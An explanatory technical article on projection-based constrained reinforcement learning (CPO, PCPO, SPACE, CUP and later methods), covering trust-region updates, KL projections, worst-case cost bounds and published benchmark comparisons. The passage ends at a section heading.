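# Learning safely from a sub-optimal baseline policy with projection-based constrained reinforcement learning

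## Learning under a cost limit with an imperfect teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment so as to earn more of a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost that must stay under a limit. Sometimes the agent also has a teacher, such as a human's recorded play, an old controller, or a policy from an earlier project. A teacher can greatly reduce the exploration needed, but it may be poor at the new task and may break the new limit. Projection-based methods can still use such a teacher as a guide. After each learning step, they move the agent's behaviour back towards the teacher's, and then back within the limit.

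The best-known method of this kind is SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration). In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) tested it on tasks including a car-racing game. The agent receives the screen as 96 by 96 colour pixels and picks one of twelve combinations of steering, gas and brake. Each episode, or attempt, has a new random track of 281 tiles. The agent earns about 3.6 points for every tile the car visits and loses one point every time step. It may brake at most five times per episode. Its teacher is a human who played the game for 20 minutes with instructions to stay in the lane but was not told about the brake limit. The researchers fitted a baseline policy to the recorded play, and it drives badly, with a reward of only about 5. This policy can stay on the road to some extent,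 but it is slow and does not account for the brake limit.

### Reward, cost and the limit

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In this field it is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and learning means changing $\theta$. The standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of the next state, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a cost $C(s,a)$. In the racing game the cost counts uses of the brake. Running $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, and two averages over trajectories describe how well the policy does:

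$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots\big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2C_2+\cdots\big].$$

Here $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trajectories. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards and costs. The basic problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is at most the limit $h_C$.

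Discounting makes less sense for a limit on brakes than for rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a brake at step 100 would count as 0.37 of a brake, and one at step 500 as less than 0.01. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set the cost discount to 1, so $h_C=5$ means five brakes, whenever they occur. Because their theory assumes a discount below 1, the proofs and experiments concern slightly different quantities.

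### What "safe" means

A policy counts as safe in this literature if $J_C(\pi)\le h_C$. This is a weaker property than the word "safe" suggests, because $J_C$ is an average over runs. A driver who never brakes in nine races and brakes fifty times in the tenth averages five brakes per race, which exactly meets a limit of five.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular, partly because this cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods can handle both. Stricter formulations require the total cost to stay under the limit with probability one, or the cost at every step to stay under a threshold. The driver with the fifty-brake race violates the probability-one constraint.

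A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of danger if the designer chooses the cost carefully. Suppose the cost is 1 for each visit to a dangerous state and 0 otherwise. The probability of ever visiting such a state is then at most the expected number of visits, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability to one percent or less. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the formulations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for discounted costs, with an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Meeting the probability limit does not guarantee meeting the expected-cost limit, because a policy can enter the dangerous region rarely but stay there for a long time. The guarantee is also weak for a cost like the brake count, where an average of five implies only that the chance of fifty or more brakes is at most one in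 ten.

Algorithms for CMDPs in continuous environments "ensure safety only at convergence" and may violate the constraint before then, according to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SPACE still violates the limit during learning, because the agent has to try actions to discover which ones satisfy it. The algorithm that Vignola and colleagues propose is designed to keep expected cost under the limit in every training episode, but it needs a prior model of the environment with a known error bound and at least one policy that stays safe in every environment the prior allows. SPACE needs neither, which is a large part of its appeal, but without them it cannot guarantee safety during training.

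### Predicting the effect of a change

Trying out every candidate policy would be slow, and in a constrained problem it would also run up costs. It helps to estimate from the current policy's own trajectories what a change would do. The tool for this is the advantage function. Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, and let $Q_R^\pi(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that. The advantage is the difference,

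$$A_R^\pi(s,a)=Q_R^\pi(s,a)-V_R^\pi(s),$$

or what the agent gains by departing from its policy once. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ has the same definition with cost in place of reward. In the racing game, the cost advantage of braking reflects the brake itself plus whatever the slower car then does to later braking.

An identity that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Kakade and Langford expresses the performance of a new policy $\pi'$ through the advantages of the old one:

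$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)\big)=\sum_{s}d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_R^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later visits discounted and the weights scaled to sum to one. The proof starts from the advantage at step $t$, which on average equals $R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_R^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_R^\pi(s_t)$. When these terms are summed along a run of $\pi'$ with weights $\gamma^t$, the $V$ terms cancel in neighbouring pairs, leaving the run's total discounted reward minus $V_R^\pi(s_0)$. Averaging over runs gives $J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)$.

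The identity is exact but hard to use, because it requires the states that the new policy will visit, and no one has run that policy yet. The usual remedy is to replace $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$. As Schulman and colleagues explain, the resulting estimate has the right value and gradient at the current policy, so it is reliable for small enough changes. The estimate doesn't determine how small those changes must be, so these methods need a separate rule for the step size.

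### Measuring a change of policy

The natural first idea is to limit how far the parameters $\theta$ move. But equal movements in $\theta$ can have very unequal effects on behaviour, so the field measures the change in action probabilities instead, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The distance between their parameters can be a misleading measure of this difference. *Natural Gradient Variational Bayes without Fisher Matrix Analytic Calculation and Its Inversion* (2023) gives an example of two pairs of distributions with the same Euclidean distance between their parameters, but KL divergences of 1.6 and $2.5\times10^{-7}$.

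For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states the agent visits, is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the second derivative of that average divergence at the current policy. It measures how strongly each small parameter change alters the action probabilities.

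The trust region is the set of policies within a small KL distance $\delta$ of the current one. Write $g$ for the gradient of expected reward. Replacing the reward by its straight-line approximation and the divergence by the quadratic one turns the learning step into a small problem with an exact answer:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

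At the optimum, $g$ must be a multiple of $F\Delta\theta$, so the step follows $F^{-1}g$, the natural gradient. The square root scales the step to reach the edge of the trust region. The natural gradient gives the largest gain for a given small KL distance and does not depend on how the policy is parameterised, as *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains. If the KL limit is replaced with a Euclidean limit on the parameters, the step follows the ordinary gradient.

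A two-parameter policy shows the difference. Suppose it draws a steering angle and a throttle setting from two independent normal distributions, and $\theta$ holds their means. The standard deviation is 0.1 for steering and 1 for throttle, so the Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Let the reward gradient be $g=(1,1)$ and the trust region $\delta=0.005$. The natural-gradient step is about $(0.001,\,0.0995)$, nearly all of it in the throttle, and its KL divergence is 0.005, which is the limit. An ordinary gradient step of the same length, about $(0.07,\,0.07)$, has a KL divergence of 0.25, fifty times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the change in steering.

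Robot simulations by Schulman and colleagues provide part of the practical case for fixing the KL distance. Their method limited the KL distance of each step to $\delta=0.01$. A natural-gradient method with a fixed step coefficient did well on the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forward. SPACE uses a much smaller $\delta$, $5\times10^{-4}$ in the racing game and $10^{-4}$ in the other tasks.

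### Projection onto a half-space

A reward step takes no account of cost and may land on a policy that is too expensive. Projection is the repair: replace the policy by the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. The true set of policies with $J_C\le h_C$ has a curved boundary that nobody can write down, so the algorithms work with a linearised constraint, a straight-line approximation around the current parameters $\theta_k$. With $c$ for the gradient of expected cost and $d=J_C(\pi_k)-h_C$ for the current excess over the limit, it reads

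$$c^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+d\le 0.$$

Picture $\theta$ as a point on a sheet of paper. The inequality draws a straight line across the sheet and permits everything on one side of it, a region that mathematicians call a half-space. A point already on the permitted side stays where it is. A point on the wrong side moves straight to the line, at a right angle to it, and stops there. In symbols, a point $\theta$ goes to

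$$\theta-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{c^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+d}{c^{\top}c}\right)c.$$

The fraction is the predicted overshoot divided by the squared length of $c$. If $c=(1,1)$ and the predicted cost is 0.1 over the limit, each parameter falls by 0.05, which lowers the predicted cost by exactly 0.1.

That is the 2-norm projection, which uses ordinary distance. The KL projection measures distance with $F$, so points at equal distance from the starting point form an ellipse instead of a circle. The projection is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the line. It lies in the direction $-F^{-1}c$ from the starting point, which is generally not at a right angle to the line.

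The projection relies on a linear approximation of the cost constraint. If the true boundary curves away from that line, the projected policy can satisfy the approximation while its cost still exceeds $h_C$. Small steps keep this error small but don't remove it.

### Distance from the teacher

The teacher enters as a baseline policy $\pi_B$, which may be sub-optimal, unsafe or both. Yang and colleagues measure a policy's distance from it by adding up KL divergences along the way:

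$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_B(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This sum covers only the states the learner visits, so what the teacher would do on a stretch of track the learner never reaches does not affect $J_D$.

The order of the two policies also matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. In a state where the only choices are to brake or not, the divergence is about 0.31 if the teacher brakes 30% of the time and the learner 1%, but about 0.78 if those percentages are swapped. Dropping one of the teacher's habits therefore adds less divergence than taking up an action the teacher avoids, which helps a learner whose teacher brakes too much.

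The policies with $J_D(\pi)\le h_D$ form the baseline region, whose size is $h_D$. The full problem is to maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C\le h_C$ and $J_D\le h_D$. The cost limit $h_C$ is part of the task and stays fixed, but SPACE may enlarge $h_D$ during training because a small region around an unsafe teacher may contain no policy that meets the cost limit.

SPACE builds on an earlier method called PCPO (Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization), and the papers on the two methods use some of the same letters for different things. The letter $a$ is the most confusing, since it also stands for an action.

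| Quantity | SPACE | PCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | $h_C$ | $h$ |
| Gradient of reward | $g$ | $g$ |
| Gradient of cost | $c$ | $a$ |
| Gradient of divergence from the baseline | $a$ | none |
| Fisher information matrix | $F$ | $H$ |
| Current cost minus the limit | $d$ | $b$ |
| Current divergence minus $h_D$ | $b$ | none |

### Why simpler uses of a teacher break the limit

The project page for SPACE, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, describes a learner driver with two instructors, a former racing driver and a former school-bus driver. Copying the racing driver is dangerous, and copying the bus driver is slow. An accurate copy reproduces the teacher's cost as well as its skill, however sophisticated the imitation algorithm. In the racing game, the human's play contains no information about the cost limit of five.

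Another option is to start from the teacher's policy and improve it by reinforcement learning. The early policies then have roughly the teacher's cost, and ordinary training on reward does not penalize that cost. Adding a cost constraint to the later training deals with this, but Yang and colleagues point out that a policy copied from a teacher often has low entropy, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on one action in each state. Such a policy may never try the alternatives that would improve it. Starting from the teacher may also be impossible if its parameters are unavailable or the new network has a different architecture.

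One approach is to add an imitation term to the objective and maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_D(\pi)$ with weight $\lambda$. Suppose that the fastest way round the track takes ten brakes and the teacher uses twenty. A weight of zero gives ten, a huge weight gives twenty, and weights in between should give something in between. Adjusting $\lambda$ cannot target five, because the expression does not include cost. One can add a weighted cost penalty, but then somebody has to find the weight that produces the right cost. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) object to the extensive tuning this takes. Keeping the cost as a hard constraint and leaving only the imitation term in the objective is more sensible, but it still constantly pulls the policy towards a teacher who may be wrong.

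### From CPO to SPACE

The work that led to SPACE began with *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017). CPO adds the cost limit to the trust-region step, so each update solves a single local problem, maximizing reward while staying within KL distance $\delta$ of the current policy and keeping predicted cost within the limit. This problem may have no solution if the current policy is already well over the limit. PCPO instead takes a reward step that ignores cost, then projects the result onto the cost constraint. SPACE adds a projection towards the baseline policy between these two steps. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's local problem.

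Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which sits oddly beside the verdict of Vignola and colleagues that such methods are safe only at convergence. The explanation is in the size of "near". The CPO bound on the cost of the next policy is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le h_C+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, over all states. Put in the trust region and reward discount from the racing game, $\delta=5\times10^{-4}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and the extra term is about $313\,\epsilon_C$. An $\epsilon_C$ of 0.02 would permit a cost more than six above a limit of five. Actual violations may be far smaller than this worst case, but a bound that loose does not rule out a training run with many of them. It also applies to an exact solution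 of CPO's update problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

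## Bringing a policy update back within the cost limit

PCPO's reward step and projection combine into a single update formula. CPO's joint problem can have no solution when the current policy is too far over the cost limit, but PCPO's formula gives an update however far over the policy is, as long as the estimated cost gradient is not zero.

### Two small problems and one formula

PCPO's reward step is the natural-gradient step. From the current parameters $\theta_k$ it leads to an intermediate point,

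$$\theta_{k+\frac12}=\theta_k+s\,F^{-1}g,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}.$$

The projection step then finds the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost constraint:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac12\big(\theta-\theta_{k+\frac12}\big)^{\top}L\,\big(\theta-\theta_{k+\frac12}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+d\le 0.$$

The matrix $L$ defines distance. $L=F$ gives the KL projection, and $L=I$, the identity matrix, gives the 2-norm projection. The cost gradient $c$ and the excess $d$ describe the policy at $\theta_k$, because the agent never runs the intermediate policy and so has no data from it.

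This problem is convex, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, pick out its solution exactly. They use a multiplier $\nu\ge 0$, which acts as a price on breaking the constraint. Besides the constraint itself, they require

$$L\,\big(\theta-\theta_{k+\frac12}\big)+\nu c=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu\,\big(c^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)+d\big)=0.$$

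The left-hand condition gives $\theta=\theta_{k+\frac12}-\nu L^{-1}c$, which fixes the direction of the correction. The right-hand one leaves two possibilities. Either $\nu=0$ and the point does not move, or the constraint holds with equality. Putting the expression for $\theta$ into that equality and solving for $\nu$ gives the full update:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+s\,F^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s\,c^{\top}F^{-1}g+d}{c^{\top}L^{-1}c}\right)L^{-1}c.$$

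The numerator is the predicted excess cost after the reward step. The denominator is the rate at which predicted cost falls along $-L^{-1}c$. When cost is nearly flat in the parameters, this rate is small and the correction becomes very long.

Each iteration runs the current policy, estimates $g$, $c$, $F$ and $d$ from the trajectories, applies the formula and discards the data. Inverting $F$ is impractical for a large network, so PCPO approximates $F^{-1}g$ and $F^{-1}c$ with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by $F$. PCPO does not need CPO's line search, which shortens a proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If there are several cost limits, PCPO can project onto each one in turn.

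The PCPO paper's statement of the projection adds the average cost advantage directly to the current cost, while its proof, like CPO, first divides that advantage by $1-\gamma$. The gradient $c$ used here is the gradient of expected cost, so it includes the division. The difference matters in an implementation because, at $\gamma=0.995$, the division makes the advantage term 200 times larger.

### When the current policy is over the limit

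Within the trust region, predicted cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,c^{\top}F^{-1}c}$. If the excess $d$ exceeds this, the trust region and the set of permitted policies do not overlap, and CPO's joint problem has no solution. This test follows from an appendix by Achiam and colleagues. The PCPO paper describes CPO's update as infeasible whenever the current policy violates the limit. That description is too broad, because CPO can correct a small violation without any special measure.

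For larger violations CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and only lowers cost:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{c^{\top}F^{-1}c}}\;F^{-1}c.$$

Consider the steering-and-throttle policy again, with $F$ having diagonal entries 100 and 1, $g=(1,1)$ and $\delta=0.005$ as before. Let the cost gradient be $c=(10,\,0.5)$, so that steering matters most for cost, and let the policy be 0.2 over the limit. CPO can lower predicted cost by at most 0.112, so it takes a recovery step, which removes a little over half the excess and lowers predicted reward by 0.054. PCPO with the KL projection removes the whole excess and lowers predicted reward by only 0.024.

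PCPO achieves this partly by leaving the trust region. Its complete update has a KL divergence of about 0.0196, four times $\delta$, because the projection problem does not limit the length of the correction. PCPO's approximate problem therefore always has a solution, but the linear estimates of reward and cost are less reliable over longer distances, so the approximation is worst when the violation is large.

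A recovery step that ignores reward can also leave the agent with low reward even after it becomes safe. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which the cost limit is zero and the agent earns its reward by entering a certain state, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best policy enters the state and chooses the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes chooses the unsafe action, entering the state adds to expected cost, so a cost-only step never makes entry more likely. The agent becomes safe, but its reward is limited by how likely it was to enter the state at the start. PCPO includes a reward step in every update, so this argument does not directly apply to it.

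Wagner and colleagues change the joint problem instead. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. With $\beta=1$ this becomes CPO. When $\beta$ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions, the exact version converges to the best reward among zero-cost policies, if any exist.

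### How far over the limit one update can go

If the current policy is within the limit, Yang and colleagues prove that one PCPO update with the KL projection has the same worst-case bounds as one CPO update, so splitting the update into two steps does not worsen the bounds. Cost can exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, and reward can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_R$ is the reward counterpart of $\epsilon_C$.

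The proof starts from an inequality by Achiam and colleagues that holds for any two policies. Estimating the new policy's cost from the states the old policy visits gives an error of at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. The projection keeps the estimate at or below $h_C$, so the remaining step is to show that $D$ is at most $\delta$. The reward step guarantees this for the intermediate policy, so the proof then only needs to show that the projection does not move the policy further from the old one.

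Projection onto a convex set is non-expansive, meaning that projecting two points never increases the distance between them. The current policy $\theta_k$ is already in the set, so projection leaves it unchanged. Projection moves the intermediate policy to $\theta_{k+1}$, which is therefore no further from $\theta_k$ than the intermediate policy was.

This follows from the triangle with corners $\theta_k$, $\theta_{k+\frac12}$ and $\theta_{k+1}$, with lengths and angles measured by $F$. The angle at $\theta_{k+1}$ must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving slightly from $\theta_{k+1}$ towards $\theta_k$ would stay inside the set and come closer to $\theta_{k+\frac12}$, so $\theta_{k+1}$ would not be the nearest point. The reward step is the side opposite this angle, so it is the longest side.

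The proof assumes that both steps use the same measure of distance, so these bounds do not apply to the 2-norm projection. It also assumes that the projection is onto a convex set. The linearised constraint defines a convex set, but the true set of neural-network parameters with $J_C\le h_C$ may not be convex. For KL divergence, the proof uses an analogous inequality and treats the divergence between nearby policies as symmetric.

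A policy that starts over the limit has further to travel. In the bounds, $\delta$ becomes

$$\delta+\frac{d^2}{2\,c^{\top}F^{-1}c}.$$

The proof splits the update into two steps. The first projects the intermediate policy onto the set of policies predicted to cost no more than the current one. That set contains the current policy, so by the earlier argument this step stays within $\delta$. The second step removes the excess $d$, and its KL divergence is the added fraction. In the steering-and-throttle example, $\delta$ and this fraction sum to 0.021, just above the update's actual KL divergence of 0.0196.

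The proof of the reward bound for this case has a gap because it drops the predicted change in reward, assuming that this change is never negative. The assumption holds for a KL projection when the policy starts within the cost limit, but fails when it starts above the limit, as the example's loss of 0.024 shows. With a discount factor near zero, almost no loss of reward would be possible under the bound, though a policy may have to lose reward to get back under the limit. Adding $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the permitted fall in reward corrects the bound. The cost bound does not have this problem.

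In the point-circle task from the PCPO experiments, a simulated point moves in a circle and the cost limit is 5. With $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the cost bound allows an overshoot of about $563\,\epsilon_C$. An episode lasts 50 steps and costs at most one per step, so no policy can cost more than 50. The bound therefore doesn't rule out any policy unless $\epsilon_C$ is below 0.08. In the two traffic tasks, with $\gamma=0.999$ and a limit of zero, the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ is about 14,000.

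The bound is somewhat tighter than these factors suggest, because $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, while the trust region controls only the average change, so a rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon_C$ large. In practice, $\epsilon_C$ is also unknown, and sampling errors in $c$ and $d$ add further error. The overshoot the bound allows grows with the step size, which is a reason to take small steps, and with the violation the update starts from.

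Much of the problem comes from the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) bounds the undiscounted long-run average cost per step. Its overshoot term depends instead on how strongly a change of policy can shift the states the agent visits in the long run. The average-cost formulation suits tasks that continue indefinitely, though the overshoot term still includes a maximum over all states.

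### PCPO's own tests

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO, unconstrained TRPO and two methods that use a weighted cost penalty. Unconstrained TRPO takes only the reward step, so it indicates how much reward is available when the cost limit is ignored. Of the two penalty methods, primal-dual optimisation raises the weight while cost is over the limit and lowers it while cost is under. The fixed-penalty method uses a weight that the researchers choose once.

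There were four kinds of task:

- **Gather:** a point or a four-legged "ant" robot collects green apples and must avoid red ones.
- **Circle:** the same two agents earn reward for moving along a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region.
- **Grid:** a controller of traffic lights earns reward for high throughput and must not keep lights red for more than seven seconds in a row.
- **Bottleneck:** a controller of autonomous cars earns reward for throughput at a merge and must not hold human drivers at low speed for more than ten seconds.

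The first two tasks each use two agents, which gives six settings. The researchers ran each method five times per setting. The primal-dual and fixed-penalty results cover only the point agent.

Overall, PCPO had more than 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than the earlier methods. At equal reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO in point-circle and 15 times fewer in point-gather. The primal-dual method adjusted its weight too slowly, and cost fluctuated. A fixed penalty brought cost close to the limit with slightly more reward than the primal-dual method, but finding a good weight took considerable effort.

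PCPO relies on estimates of $c$ and $d$ to locate the boundary, and small samples make those estimates noisy. In another test, with 1% of the original data, or 500 samples per update, reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still met the limits quickly and did better than CPO on both.

These results show that PCPO recovers quickly, but the comparison was unfavorable to CPO. All methods used $\delta=10^{-4}$, whereas Achiam and colleagues had used 0.01. The length of CPO's recovery step is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so this change made the step ten times shorter. PCPO's projection is designed to remove all of the predicted excess, regardless of $\delta$. A small trust region therefore slows CPO's recovery far more than PCPO's.

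The comparison also left out cost shaping, which the CPO experiments used as a safety margin. Cost shaping adds to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues found that this margin almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors. PCPO might have benefited too, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods perform against each other when both are well tuned.

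The PCPO paper reports that only PCPO learned policies within the limit in every task, but its appendix includes an exception. In the grid task, PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which does not account for the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to the Fisher matrix, which was so badly conditioned that ten conjugate-gradient iterations gave a poor estimate of $F^{-1}c$. Twenty iterations gave a more accurate direction and lower constraint cost, but required more computation.

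### Projection without the Fisher matrix

CUP (Constrained Update Projection) keeps the two steps but computes them differently. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object that CPO and PCPO replace a non-convex problem with linear and quadratic approximations whose error is unknown, and require the inverse of a huge Fisher matrix. CUP's reward step maximises an estimate of reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the current policy, which produces an intermediate policy. The projection step then looks for the policy closest to this intermediate policy that satisfies the cost limit. To satisfy it, a policy's estimated cost plus a margin that grows with the size of the change must be within the limit.

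This projection has no closed-form solution, so CUP takes ordinary gradient steps on the policy while adjusting a multiplier $\nu$, which rises when the measured cost is over the limit and falls towards zero when it is under. This avoids the matrix inverse but reintroduces a learned weight that may lag behind the policy. The PCPO paper criticises primal-dual methods for this lag, although in CUP the weight affects only the projection.

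Yang, Ji and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots. The table gives average reward, then average cost, over the last 500 iterations of ten runs.

| Task (cost limit) | CPO | PCPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,030 / 120.8 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 876 / 76.6 | 215 / 36.6 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 19 / 42.1 | 38 / 74.4 | 33 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid (20) | 327 / 26.1 | 962 / 48.7 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
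| Humanoid circle (50) | 238 / 43.6 | 525 / 50.8 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP met all five limits. PCPO exceeded four, three of them by a wide margin, and had a higher cost than CPO in those four tasks. This nearly reverses the result in PCPO's own paper. CUP's developers ran this comparison and, like PCPO's, had their own method to promote, so neither set of results settles the ranking. But together they show that PCPO's advantage over CPO depends heavily on the task and the settings.

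CUP's theory is less of an advance than its results. The theory extends earlier bounds to generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard way to reduce noise by blending estimates over different time spans. When estimates are blended, the new bound contains the number of states as a factor. The bound is therefore infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, which has infinitely many states. Without blending, the bound reduces to CPO's.

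A newer method turns the projection itself into a penalty. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, begin with the shortest step back to the linearised cost boundary, which is the 2-norm projection from the current policy. They regard taking the whole step at once as too aggressive when gradient estimates are noisy, so they aim for a fraction $\alpha$ of it. They then add to the training objective the term

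$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0,\,\text{excess cost})^2}{\|c\|^2},$$

whose gradient at the current policy gives exactly that partial step. The term vanishes once the policy is within the limit, so it does not move the KKT points of the original problem.

CSPO also keeps an ordinary multiplier, and the new term compensates for the multiplier's delay by acting as soon as a violation appears. Dividing by $\|c\|^2$ makes the correction smaller where the cost is steeper. On navigation and locomotion tasks, Belouadah and colleagues found that CSPO returned to safety faster and earned higher rewards within the limit than existing primal-dual and penalty methods.

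*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. If the limits apply to average costs, the safe distribution closest to the original in KL divergence is the original with each outcome reweighted by $\exp(-\lambda^{\top}\mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ lists the outcome's costs and $\lambda$ lists the multipliers. The paper uses this formula to derive a training method, SAFETY-GRPO. Computing the projection directly is difficult, so the method trains the model with a cost penalty and raises the multipliers until the limits hold.

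### Several limits, unknown limits and prevention

Other recent work extends the approach to several constraints. PCPO's alternating projections satisfy one limit at a time, and correcting for one can partly undo the correction for another. *MDPO* (2026), a method for robot hands, first takes a reward step with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits policy changes by clipping the objective. MDPO then makes one joint projection for total cost and constraints on individual states. This separation keeps reward and safety signals from competing within the same step. FPMCO, described in Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), also projects for several constraints and uses first-order optimisation to reduce the computation.

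When there is no usable cost gradient, Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, estimate a safe region of parameters around the current policy from trial runs and bounds on how fast the safety measures can change as the parameters move. They then project each gradient update into that region by solving a convex problem. The method relies on a backup controller and needs valid bounds, which are hard to establish for a neural network acting in a complicated environment.

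*SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) first solves for an improved policy that provably moves towards the safe set, without restricting it to what a network can represent. It then trains the network to copy that solution. This is meant to make learning more stable early on, before the agent has learned where the boundary is. Some of the improvement can still be lost if the network copies the solution imperfectly.

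Projection can also act on the gradients instead of the policy. When the direction that improves task performance conflicts with the one that reduces risk, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) removes from each the part that opposes the other. Combining the resulting directions then improves task performance and reduces risk to first order, and a condition on curvature extends this to finite steps. This method reduces risk, whereas PCPO aims for a particular cost limit in every update.

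Two other methods try to prevent violations before a projection is needed. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, also abbreviated PCPO, adds a penalty as the policy approaches the limit. C-TRPO, from *Embedding Safety into RL*, changes the measure of distance so that the trust region contains only safe policies, and a reward step inside it needs no correction. Estimation errors can still push the policy over the limit, and C-TRPO then uses the same kind of cost-only recovery as CPO, as Wagner and colleagues point out.

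## Adding the baseline policy in a three-step update

SPACE keeps PCPO's reward step and cost projection and adds another projection between them. If the reward step takes the policy outside the baseline region, this projection brings it back to the region's edge. However, Yang and colleagues' formula for the whole update does not follow this order of steps, and it can leave the policy over the cost limit even when every estimate is exact.

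### Collecting data and estimating gradients

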